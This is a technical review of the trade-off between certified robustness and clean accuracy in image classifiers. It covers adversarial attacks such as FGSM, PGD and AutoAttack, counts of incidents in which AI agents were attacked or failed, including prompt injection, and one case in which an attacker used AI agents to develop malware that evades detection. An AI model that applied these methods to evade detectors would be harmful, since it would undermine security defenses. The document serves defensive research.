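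For *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* (2024), Tuovinen and Halunen searched six public databases in November 2023 for cases in which someone had deliberately exploited a weakness in an AI component and caused real harm. Six incidents met all their criteria, 27 met them in part, and eight lacked enough detail to judge. Most of the 27 were demonstrations by people with no harmful intent. In the one of the six closest to a textbook adversarial example, small edits to Facebook posts got false claims about COVID-19 past the site's filters. In the costliest, criminals in China hijacked a camera to get past a tax system's face recognition and issued $77 million in fake invoices. Tuovinen and Halunen warn that their search probably missed some incidents, and companies have little reason to publish such cases.

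The newest count covers AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists 199 incidents from 2025 and the first ten months of 2026. Of the 72 that caused harm in actual use, 62 had no attacker. Only two of the 72 involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, although researchers had demonstrated that attack on commercial products 76 times. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in 2026, while those with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. Agents differ from image classifiers, so these numbers are not direct evidence about pixel changes. But in this field too, researchers concentrate on attackers while ordinary failures cause most of the recorded harm.

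Other figures for 2026 are much higher. In a survey that the security company Darktrace published through the Cloud Security Alliance, nearly 62% of organizations reported either a deepfake used to deceive people or an attempt to trick a voice or face check with AI-generated material, and 32% reported prompt injection. Criminals do attack systems that use AI, but a deepfake is a whole new recording rather than a slightly altered one, so a certificate with a small radius would not cover it.

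The evidence therefore best supports a narrow claim, that attackers rarely seem to calculate tiny changes from a model's internals. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, still cited Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence that any real intruder had done so. But attackers can also find small changes by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker could make random edits to a file and keep whichever best confuses the detector. Certificates cover those changes too, so they could still be useful even if attackers never use a model's internals.

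### Accuracy when conditions change

Even without attackers, a deployed model receives inputs that differ from its test data. Most of the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues set aside differed in this way, for example because a company had introduced a new logo. In a poster on the same study, they attribute most of the detector's failures to natural changes that its developers could not have predicted.

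*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports that, across many models, those with higher clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary test data) were generally also more accurate on data gathered under different conditions. The pattern held for new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, photographs of wild animals and a task of judging how objects are positioned. If certified models follow the same pattern, their lower clean accuracy means they will also be less accurate when conditions change.

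The correlation was weaker on some sets of artificially degraded CIFAR-10 images and on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for medical diagnosis. The Camelyon17 result matters more for this debate because medical errors can be fatal. A hospital could not safely assume that the model with the best test score would also be the best on its own slides. Even where the correlation holds, all the models can become much less accurate under new conditions while keeping roughly the same order.

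*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, by Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, reports tests of 36 vision models in which larger models did better on average against a mix of attacks that included image corruption and changes of artistic style. An operator whose main worry is bad weather or a new camera therefore has some reason to choose the largest and most accurate model available. This reason would disappear if robust training turned out to protect against the same disturbances.

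### Unequal losses across classes

The loss of accuracy can be much larger for particular classes than it is on average. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, each class's error rate on clean images was within about five points of 7%. After adversarial training, the average error was 15.5%, with 6.1% for cars and 32.8% for cats.

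The adversarially trained network had a much higher clean error on cats than on cars, and it was also much less robust on cats. Under attack, it misclassified 82.4% of cat images and 34.3% of car images.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found gaps between classes across many datasets and network designs, and adversarial training tended to widen them. The gaps arise partly because some classes look alike, so the network confuses them more easily. The researchers tried to close the gaps by giving the weaker classes more weight in training, but this lowered overall accuracy or robustness. Others have since tried many remedies, such as adjusting the strength of the training attacks for each class. *GF-Score* (2026), which reviews these attempts, cites differences in robust accuracy of more than 30 points between classes.

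Such gaps could make a small average loss unacceptable, for example if a vehicle's classifier lost three points of accuracy overall but most of the new errors fell on pedestrians. However, these experiments used adversarial training, not certified training, and most of their classes were kinds of object. They give a developer good reason to check a certified model class by class, but they do not establish how large the gaps would be or whether similar gaps would appear between groups of people.

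### Protections outside the model

People who favor accuracy can still protect the model by restricting access to it, adding other checks and having people review doubtful cases.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do with their systems. In 75.5% of cases outsiders had no access to the model, and in 36.5% they could not submit any queries. Only 4.1% of respondents reported conditions that would let an attacker both inspect the model and choose its inputs, as the standard threat model assumes. Roughly another 34.6% reported conditions that would let an attacker submit inputs but not inspect the model. About a quarter of the participants left at least one access question unanswered, so the true shares could be higher. Keeping a model secret also gives only limited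 protection, because an attack computed on one model sometimes works on another.

Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook's spam defenses put several checks between an attacker and the classifier. The system first checks whether a program is performing the action, which blocks attackers who need to send many trial inputs quickly. It then checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether its behavior resembles a spammer's. The classifier examines the content only after these checks. An attacker whose post is blocked usually can't tell which check stopped it, so they learn little about how to improve the next attempt.

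Using several sensors can help in a similar way. Tuovinen and Halunen note that a flat photograph can fool simple face recognition, while fooling more advanced systems requires a specially made mask. The iPhone X, for example, measures depth as well as brightness. But Gilmer and colleagues point out that people have fooled that system too, so a second measurement makes an attack harder but not impossible.

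Human review worked as intended for the 9,174 phishing pages that the detector referred to analysts. The possibility of review also weakens some attacks. Gilmer and colleagues consider a driver who alters a license plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. People may check the photographs, and anyone ticketed by mistake can contest the ticket, so the driver would do better to hide the plate from people as well. Review helps less when the model is wrong with high confidence, because analysts then have no reason to check its output.

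A phishing contest in 2021 gives some idea of how much secrecy alone protects a detector. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors, whose workings they could not see. Four teams succeeded on every page with every detector. They used between 320 and 9,982 queries, and one person working alone finished within 12 days. Contestants could try as often as they liked and saw a probability after each attempt, so an operator who hides these scores and limits the number of attempts makes evasion harder.

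Ordinary security work may also be a better first investment than a robust model. Grosse et al., in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, collected 32 AI security incidents and found that many came from neglecting established good practice. An operator can use the same security measures with a certified model. They favor the more accurate model only because they let fewer attacks through, which leaves fewer errors for a certificate to prevent.

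### Whether past rarity predicts future attacks

Attackers choose whatever gives the best return, so they may avoid a method for years and then adopt it when it becomes cheaper or when easier ones stop working. In 2022 Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, explained why adversarial examples were not a priority there. He argued that the expensive part for a criminal was building a tool that could produce many different attacks with no obvious features in common, not calculating a single adversarial example.

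AI has since made that work cheaper. *AI Security 2026* (Sophos, 2026) describes an attacker the company found in a customer's network in May 2026. The attacker was using about a dozen AI agents to write malware and test it against three security companies' products, including Sophos' own. The agents produced nearly 80 modules and more than 70 techniques for avoiding detection, and improved them after each round of tests. The attacker later used them to steal data and deploy ransomware. One case does not establish a trend, but it undermines any forecast based on what skilled labor cost in 2022.

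Practitioners' lack of concern is also weak evidence that the danger is small. In their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues found that people who knew more about attacks on machine learning worried more about them. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed only 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, and found that concern was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. Some people who dismiss these attacks may therefore not know much about them. Sophos is an exception, because its specialists knew the attacks well and still put other threats first.

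More attacks would not necessarily make certificates more valuable. Malware authors can rewrite a whole program and phishers can remove a logo, so if a certified model stopped every small change, they would make large ones. The argument from changing incentives supports certification only where attackers have a reason to stay within the certified radius, or where larger changes would trigger another defense.

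### What an average leaves out

Clean accuracy is also a poor guide to which inputs will fail. In a separate passage of the 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues, coauthor Ian Goodfellow disagreed with the rest of the team about the test set attack. He argued that, for security, how often random inputs cause errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find an error, whether it can be repeated, and whether it also fools other models.

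Goodfellow's example was the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack that shifts every pixel up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction most increases the model's error. The resulting images are so rare among all possible images that random sampling would practically never find one. Yet an attacker can make them on demand, and most undefended models misclassify them with very high probability. Two models with the same clean accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how easily an attacker can fool them.

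An attacker can also reuse a mistake. The six incidents Tuovinen and Halunen describe include a coordinated campaign that uploaded many versions of a suicide video to TikTok and got past its moderation software. If one version gets through, a thousand people can post it, and the software's error rate on ordinary videos is no longer a good guide to how many harmful ones users will see.

Goodfellow argues that developers should estimate the conditions of actual use, because assuming that an attacker is never present is usually too optimistic and assuming that one is always present is too pessimistic. For one robust model in the paper, the lower clean accuracy was worth accepting only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

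## How much accuracy a guarantee costs and whether the loss is unavoidable

A break-even point such as Goodfellow's 7.1% depends on how much clean accuracy the operator gives up. With current certified models, that loss ranges from about six percentage points to more than forty, depending on the task, the method and, above all, the size of the input changes that the certificate covers.

### Current figures

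For Lipschitz bounds, the newest ImageNet results come from LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues, 2026), a network with up to two billion parameters. For l-infinity changes on CIFAR-10, recent progress has come from distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network, its teacher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) both use adversarially trained teachers. The second paper also lists results for SortNet, an older network with a built-in Lipschitz bound. In medicine, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports certificates for chest X-rays.

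The table sets these results beside the 2022 smoothing results of Carlini and colleagues.

| Task | Norm and radius | Model | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | none | Ordinary classifier | 88.6% | none | Carlini and colleagues |
| ImageNet | l2, 0.5 | Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | 82.8% | 71.1% | Carlini and colleagues |
| ImageNet | l2, 1.0 | Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | 77.1% | 54.3% | Carlini and colleagues |
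| ImageNet | l2, 2.0 | Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | 60.0% | 29.5% | Carlini and colleagues |
| ImageNet | l2, 36/255 (0.14) | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | l2, 1.0 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels | l-infinity, 1/255 | Distilled network | 28.6% | 14.1% | De Palma |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned | 91.2% | 65.5% | Carlini and colleagues |
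| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 (0.14) | LipNeXt with generated training data | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 108/255 (0.42) | LipNeXt with generated training data | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 2/255 | Distilled network | 79.2% | 65.1% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 2/255 | Distilled network | 81.6% | 64.4% | De Palma |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | Distilled network | 53.7% | 35.8% | Melis and colleagues |
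| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | Distilled network | 55.2% | 35.1% | De Palma |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% | Melis and colleagues |
| Chest X-rays | l2, 0.5 | Hybrid of smoothing and Lipschitz bounds | 81.6% | 61.9% | Dhar and colleagues |
| Chest X-rays | l2, 1.0 | Hybrid of smoothing and Lipschitz bounds | 71.7% | 41.4% | Dhar and colleagues |

Rows with different norms or radii are not directly comparable because their certificates cover different sets of changes. A model that certifies 82% of images at a tiny radius may protect users less than one that certifies 40% at a large radius.

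Clean accuracy falls steeply as the guaranteed radius grows. In the smoothing rows for ImageNet, guarantees at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 lower it by about 6, 12 and 29 points. The two LipNeXt rows for ImageNet come from models with the same architecture, each trained for a different radius. The model for radius 1.0 has clean accuracy 16 points lower than the other model, so that part of the loss comes from training for the larger radius.

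At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, the 2022 smoothing method still beats LipNeXt by 36 points in clean accuracy and 32 in certified accuracy. The comparison favors the smoothing method because its components were pretrained on other data, its certificates have a small chance of error, and each certificate takes far more computation. Another smoothing method from 2022, DensePure, certifies 67.0% at this radius, according to a comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026).

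The 2026 chest X-ray certificates depend on a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and the argument for that bound has a gap. Dhar and colleagues state that each block of the network can double the constant, but also that a stack of any number of blocks has a constant of at most 2. Multiplying the bounds for ten blocks would give 1,024. Until someone resolves this, their result for ordinary randomized smoothing on the same X-rays is safer to use. It certified 43.5% at radius 0.5, with 77.4% clean accuracy.

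The other result is missing from the table because it is not a certificate in the sense used here. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report 90.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 78.2% "certified" accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5, which would easily be the best result at that radius. However, they estimate the Lipschitz constant of their image encoder with a sampling method called CLEVER. If the estimate is too low, the radius is too large, so the 78.2% figure is promising but unproven.

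### Comparing certificates across norms

Some comparisons between norms are still possible, because a certificate for a large set of changes also covers every smaller set inside it. On CIFAR-10, changing each of the 3,072 values by at most 2/255 gives an l2 length of at most

(2/255) × √3072 ≈ 0.43.

A certificate at l2 radius 0.5 therefore covers all changes within an l-infinity radius of 2/255, so the fine-tuned smoothing model of Carlini and colleagues certifies at least 65.5% of images at that radius. The distilled networks of 2026 certify about as many, but their clean accuracy is about 80%, compared with 91% for the smoothing model. This isn't a fair comparison of methods, because the smoothing model had the same advantages as on ImageNet. But it shows that an operator who can accept a probabilistic certificate need not lose 20 points of clean accuracy at this radius. The ordinary classifier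 behind the smoothing model scored 97.9%, so the loss was about seven points.

The same approach does not help at 8/255, where the l2 length of a perturbation can reach 1.74. The smoothing model certifies only 35.5% of inputs at a radius of 1.0, and fewer at larger radii.

### Why each method loses accuracy

Smoothing loses accuracy because noise hides detail. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 moves a full-size ImageNet image by an l2 distance of about 97, which is σ times the square root of 150,528, the number of values in the image. To certify a radius of 0.5, the base classifier has to recognize images almost 200 times that far from the original. It often can, because random noise does much less harm than an attack of the same length, but the noise still removes fine texture.

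A denoiser cannot restore that texture. Diffusion models normally remove noise in many small steps, which gives sharper pictures, but Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate when the model made a single estimate of the clean image. They suggest that all the available information about the original is already present at the first step, and that later steps can only destroy some of it because they add a little fresh noise.

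Interval bound propagation loses accuracy because training distorts the network to suit a loose bound. A small example shows how. Put three points on a line at −1, 0 and 1, and let the middle one belong to a different class from the outer two. A simple network computes the score

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

and answers "middle" if the score is below a threshold. With the threshold at 1/2, every point is robust up to a radius of 1/2, which is the best possible. For inputs within α of 0, however, interval arithmetic lets each ReLU reach α at the same time, so its upper bound on the score is 2α instead of α. It can prove the middle point robust only up to 1/4.

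A developer who wants the largest provable radius for all three points would raise the threshold to 2/3. This increases the provable radius to 1/3 but reduces the true radius of the outer points from 1/2 to 1/3, so the network becomes less robust even though a crude method can prove more about it. In a real network, optimizing for the provable radius has the same effect across millions of weights at once and also lowers clean accuracy.

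Distillation can recover some of the lost accuracy. Melis and colleagues train a teacher on attacked images, then train a student to minimize a weighted sum of two losses. One compares the student's class probabilities for an attacked image with the teacher's for the clean version, and the other is the usual IBP loss. As they reduced the weight on the IBP loss, clean accuracy rose steadily, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. The initial rise suggests that heavier weights had restricted the network more than the proofs required. De Palma's method instead trains the student to match the teacher's internal features, the values just before the last layer, and includes interval bounds on those features in the loss. When Melis and colleagues trained both methods under the same conditions for radius 2/255, feature matching gave about two points more clean accuracy and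 five points less certified accuracy.

Comparing the teachers with their students also shows how much of the accuracy loss comes from requiring a proof. Each teacher has the same architecture as its student but far higher clean accuracy (88.7% against 79.2% at radius 2/255, and 73.6% against 53.7% at 8/255). The teachers withstand standard attacks somewhat better too, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images for any teacher within 1,000 seconds per image. For these small networks, making robustness provable lowers clean accuracy by about 10 percentage points at the smaller radius and 20 at the larger one, in addition to any loss from adversarial training.

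Lipschitz methods lose accuracy because they require large margins and build the network out of layers whose constants are easy to bound. A limit on the Lipschitz constant does not by itself rule out any classifier with a finite constant. If a network's scores have a constant of 50, dividing them all by 50 gives a network with a constant of 1 and the same labels. The margins shrink by the same factor, so the certified radii don't change either.

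Such layers make some functions hard to fit. Hu and colleagues note that earlier Lipschitz networks often underfit even small datasets, meaning they fit their own training images poorly. The certified radius can also be too small, even when the Lipschitz constant is known exactly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that for two classes, the certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary only if the score rises at the maximum rate all the way from the boundary to the input. If the score rises more slowly anywhere along the way, the network is more robust than its certificate states.

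### A distribution in which the conflict is unavoidable

These losses come from particular methods, and a better method might avoid them, but for some data no method can. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proves this for a simple constructed distribution, in which any classifier with very high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy.

Each input belongs to class +1 or −1 with equal probability. It has one strong feature and many weak ones:

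- The strong feature equals the class with probability p, and its opposite otherwise. Take p = 0.95.
- Each of d weak features equals the class times a small number η, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. Take d = 10,000 and η = 0.03.

A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 is very informative. It has a mean of 0.03 or −0.03, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average gives the right class 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

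Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. This is small compared with the noise, but the attacker can shift all the weak features in the same direction and turn each mean of 0.03 into −0.03. The average then almost always points to the wrong class, and its accuracy drops from 99.87% to 0.13%. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature keeps its 95% accuracy under attack.

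No cleverer combination of the features escapes the conflict. Consider an attacked input of class +1 whose strong feature is correct. Its weak features now look like those of class −1, so it looks just like an unaltered input of class −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong. A classifier cannot tell the two apart. Whenever it is right about one, it is wrong about the other. The attacked inputs of this kind are 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as common as their unaltered doubles, so the classifier's accuracy under attack can be at most 19 times its error rate on clean inputs. In general,

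robust accuracy ≤ (p/(1 − p)) × clean error.

At 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy can be at most 19%. The limit rises to 38% at 98% clean accuracy and 76% at 96%, and at 95% it no longer rules out any useful level of robustness. The theorem proves that clean and robust accuracy can conflict, but it does not imply that robustness must require a large loss of clean accuracy. In this example, giving up less than five points of clean accuracy raises robust accuracy from almost zero to 95%. The losses in the table are often much larger, with much smaller gains in robustness.

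### Why well-separated classes do not settle the matter

Yang and colleagues argued more hopefully in 2020 that the trade-off is not inherent in data like CIFAR-10. They proved that if all possible inputs of different classes lie more than 2ε apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at radius ε. This classifier chooses the class with the member nearest to the input. An input that moves by ε is still within ε of its own class and more than ε from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. They found that CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are more than three times as far apart as the proof requires for a radius of 8/255.

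The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data. Yang and colleagues assume a gap between the classes everywhere. The distribution used by Tsipras and colleagues has no such gap, because the same input can belong to either class, although one class is usually far more likely.

Measuring distances in a dataset cannot show which assumption is right. Suppose someone drew 50,000 examples from the overlapping distribution above. With 10,000 noisy dimensions, two examples nearly always differ by a large amount in some feature, and the closest pair from different classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart in the l-infinity norm. A radius of 0.06 requires a separation of only 0.12, so the sample would easily pass the separation test even though the trade-off is unavoidable in the population.

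For photographs, the better argument for separation is that people assign the labels, and a faint pattern rarely changes which object they see. In a small human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, about 90% of strongly attacked CIFAR-10 images still fit their original labels. This suggests that a classifier could in principle be about 90% accurate under such attacks, though the study is too small to establish a precise upper limit.

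A classifier that exists in principle may still be hard to learn. The nearest-member rule requires every possible photograph of each class. With only the training images, it is robust on those images but mislabels most new CIFAR-10 photographs, because two pictures of cats can differ in nearly every pixel. Yang and colleagues therefore attributed the observed trade-off to training methods that either fail to make networks smooth enough or generalize badly to new images.

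Learning a robust classifier can also take much more data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyzes a model with two Gaussian classes in which one labeled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. Learning a robust one takes a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions. In that model, a developer with too little data would see a trade-off between accuracy and robustness that more data could remove.

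A later theorem covers cases between full separation and heavy overlap. As Emmanouilidis and colleagues describe it, each class must have a compact region that holds all but a share δ of its inputs, and at most a share γ of its inputs may lie within 2ε of the other classes' regions. A classifier then exists whose error under attack is at most δ + γ, so a few ambiguous images lower the achievable accuracy under attack by only a few points. The theorem is hard to apply to photographs because nobody knows how to find these regions in pixel space.

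### Proved limits of smoothing and interval arithmetic

Other theorems concern the methods of proof. They can explain why certified accuracy is low even when a robust classifier exists.

For smoothing, the limit depends on the number of pixels. A change of at most ε to each of d values can have an l2 length of ε√d, so a certificate that measures l2 length has to cover larger changes in larger images. On a full-size ImageNet image, covering changes of up to 8/255 per value requires an l2 radius of about 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing can certify at most about 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. Clean accuracy in the table is already down to 60% at σ = 1, the highest noise level listed.

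Switching to another kind of noise does not solve this. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for a wide class of noise distributions that treat every pixel independently and alike, the largest certifiable l-infinity radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate. Higher resolution helps somewhat, because neighboring pixels are partly redundant and a denoiser can average over them. The theorem also does not apply to l2 certificates, where smoothing does best. An operator who needs protection against small changes to every pixel of a large image will probably have to use a method that examines the network's internals.

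*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* proves that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness requirement on those points that interval arithmetic cannot prove. It also gives sets of well-separated points that no network with one hidden layer can provably classify with the desired radius using interval arithmetic.

The three points on a line show why this is less damaging than it sounds. Replace the score |x| by

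ReLU(x − 0.4) + ReLU(−x − 0.4),

which stays at zero until the input is 0.4 away from the middle, and set the threshold to about 0.13. Interval arithmetic can now prove a radius of about 0.47 for all three points, up from 1/3. Making the flat part wider brings the provable radius still closer to 1/2, though no single network reaches every radius below 1/2. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) proved a general result of this kind in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*. For any continuous function and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds that are accurate to within that tolerance.

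So suitable networks exist here too, and the practical question is again whether training can find them at a reasonable size. None of these theorems gives a number to compare with the 54% and 36% in the table.

### What larger models and more data have achieved

If the loss comes mainly from networks that are too small or trained on too few images, clean and certified accuracy should rise together as developers scale up, and for LipNeXt they often do. Hu and colleagues trained models of several sizes on 400 ImageNet classes and certified them at an l2 radius of 1.0. Quadrupling the network's width raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of leveling off. Adding depth helped less, as going from 8 to 64 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.9% and doubling the depth again added nothing.

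These gains require many more parameters, since a network four times as wide has about 16 times as many. On all 1,000 classes, going from one to two billion parameters added only about one point to both accuracies, at either radius. At that rate, LipNeXt would have to be far larger to come near the smoothing results through size alone.

Data made a bigger difference in some of their experiments. On CIFAR-10, quadrupling the network's size without adding data improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness at larger radii. They attribute the drop to robust overfitting, in which robustness on the training images stops carrying over to new ones. They then trained the larger network with additional images from a diffusion model. The table shows accuracy in percent for each stage.

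| LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million parameters | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| 256 million parameters | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| 256 million parameters, generated images added | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| 512 million parameters, generated images added | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The generated images raised certified accuracy at the largest radius by 11.6 points and clean accuracy by 3.2. Since both rose, at least part of the trade-off in earlier models came from a shortage of data rather than an unavoidable conflict, as the work of Schmidt and colleagues suggests.

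The last row is less encouraging, because doubling the network again added 4.5 points of clean accuracy but less than one point of certified accuracy at 72/255 and 108/255. LipNeXt's clean accuracy was 5.5 points higher than that of the best earlier Lipschitz network with generated data, but its certified accuracy at 108/255 was only 1.3 points higher, up from 54.5%. Recent progress has mostly improved certified models' accuracy on ordinary images and against tiny changes.

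The pattern is clearer for l-infinity changes. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, plain IBP training, a 2018 method, certifies 56.0% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 35.3% at 8/255. Their method certifies nine points more at 2/255 and half a point more at 8/255. Clean accuracy at 8/255 improved more, from 48.5% to 53.7%.

A better verifier could close little of the gap at the larger radius, 8/255. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes complete verification as a major computational bottleneck for certified training, and its new benchmark includes cases that a leading verifier could not settle. But the distilled network of Melis and colleagues classifies only 36.7% of images correctly under standard attacks at 8/255, and the verifier certifies 35.8%. A perfect verifier would therefore add at most about one point at that radius,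 and could add about three at 2/255.

The networks themselves are therefore the main obstacle at 8/255. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius. SortNet, which uses a different architecture, reaches 40.4% certified accuracy there, so the ReLU figure of about 36% is not a limit of the task. At 2/255, however, SortNet certifies only 56.9%, about eight points less than the distilled networks. No known theorem explains why certified accuracy at 8/255 should stop near 40% when people still recognize about 90% of the attacked images. Today's architectures and training methods are probably inadequate, but an operator choosing a model now has to accept the loss whatever its cause.

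## What a proof adds to testing by attack

An operator who cannot accept that loss can use adversarial training instead and check the result with strong attacks. At radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained model classifies 93.7% of clean images correctly, and 73.7% under the strongest known attacks. The best certified accuracy at that radius is about 40%, from a model with 55% clean accuracy. The adversarially trained model is ahead on both figures, so the argument for the certified model depends on how likely a new attack is to lower the 73.7% and on how reliable the proofs are.

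### Adversarial training and its current scores

Adversarial training looks for the network weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is a training image, y is its class, and the loss L grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum represents an attacker who makes the most damaging change within the radius, and the outer minimum represents a developer who adjusts the weights to withstand it. The developer approximates the inner maximum with projected gradient descent, an attack that calculates how each pixel affects the loss, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss, pulls back any pixel that has left the allowed range, and repeats. With ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

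A network can learn to resist the attack used in training but little else. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) discusses an extreme case called catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained with a one-step attack still resists that attack but suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks.

Testers therefore use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four varied attacks, and count an image as robust only if every attack fails. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, one pushing the image away from its correct class and the other toward chosen wrong classes. The third looks for the smallest change that moves the image into a wrong class. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random, so it still works when gradients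 are useless.

The public leaderboard RobustBench runs AutoAttack on published models and also records any stronger attack that lowers a score. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed 186 models from the leaderboard.

| Benchmark | Norm and radius | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | Best listed | 93.7% | 73.7% | RobustBench |
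| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | Average of 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | Average of 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | Best listed | 78.8% | 62.1% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | Average of 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | Bunzel |

The ImageNet figures have no certified counterpart. A change of 4/255 to every value of a full-size image has an l2 length of about 6.1, and smoothing certifies fewer than 30% of images even at a length of 2. The 62.1% may also not be the best result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports that training on web-scale image data beat the previous ImageNet record for l-infinity attacks by 11.4 points.

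Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, though less than certification does. On ImageNet, Bunzel compared every robust model with an ordinary network of the same design and found that the robust ones were 8.5 points less accurate on average.

### Why certified networks also did worse under attack

A gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack could simply mean that the proofs are too weak. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) removed this ambiguity by running the same attacks, an extended version of AutoAttack, on networks from adversarial training and from four methods of certified training, including IBP. The table shows how much higher the error rate of the best certified method was than that of adversarial training, in percentage points.

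| Dataset | l-infinity radius | l2 radius | Extra errors on clean images | Extra errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.75 | up to 2 | 6 for l2; fewer errors than adversarial training for l-infinity |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 36/255 | up to 25 | up to 15 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 5/255 | up to 35 | up to 20 |

Except on MNIST with l-infinity changes, the certified networks made more errors under the same attacks, so they were less robust, and weak proofs alone cannot explain the gap. De Bartolomeis and colleagues propose that unstable neurons help explain it. A ReLU neuron is unstable if some allowed changes to the image switch it on and others switch it off.

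Suppose the neuron's input can range from 1 to 3. The ReLU passes it on unchanged, so a bound can be exact. If the input can range from −1 to 1, the output follows a bent line, which is hard to handle in a proof. A convex relaxation replaces the bent line with a simpler region that contains it. At input 0 the true output is 0, but the region allows values up to 0.5. With many such unstable neurons, training guards against outputs that no real attack could produce. It then penalizes the network for making safe distinctions, and the network loses some of them.

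The gap widened with a larger radius, a smaller distance between the classes, and allowed changes that point more directly toward the decision boundary. To test the last factor, the researchers first let the attacker change inputs only along a few random directions, then added more directions. On an artificial task of distinguishing points on an inner sphere from points on an outer one, the gap grew to 25 percentage points on clean inputs and 45 under attack. On CIFAR-10, it grew to 15 on clean inputs and 5 under attack.

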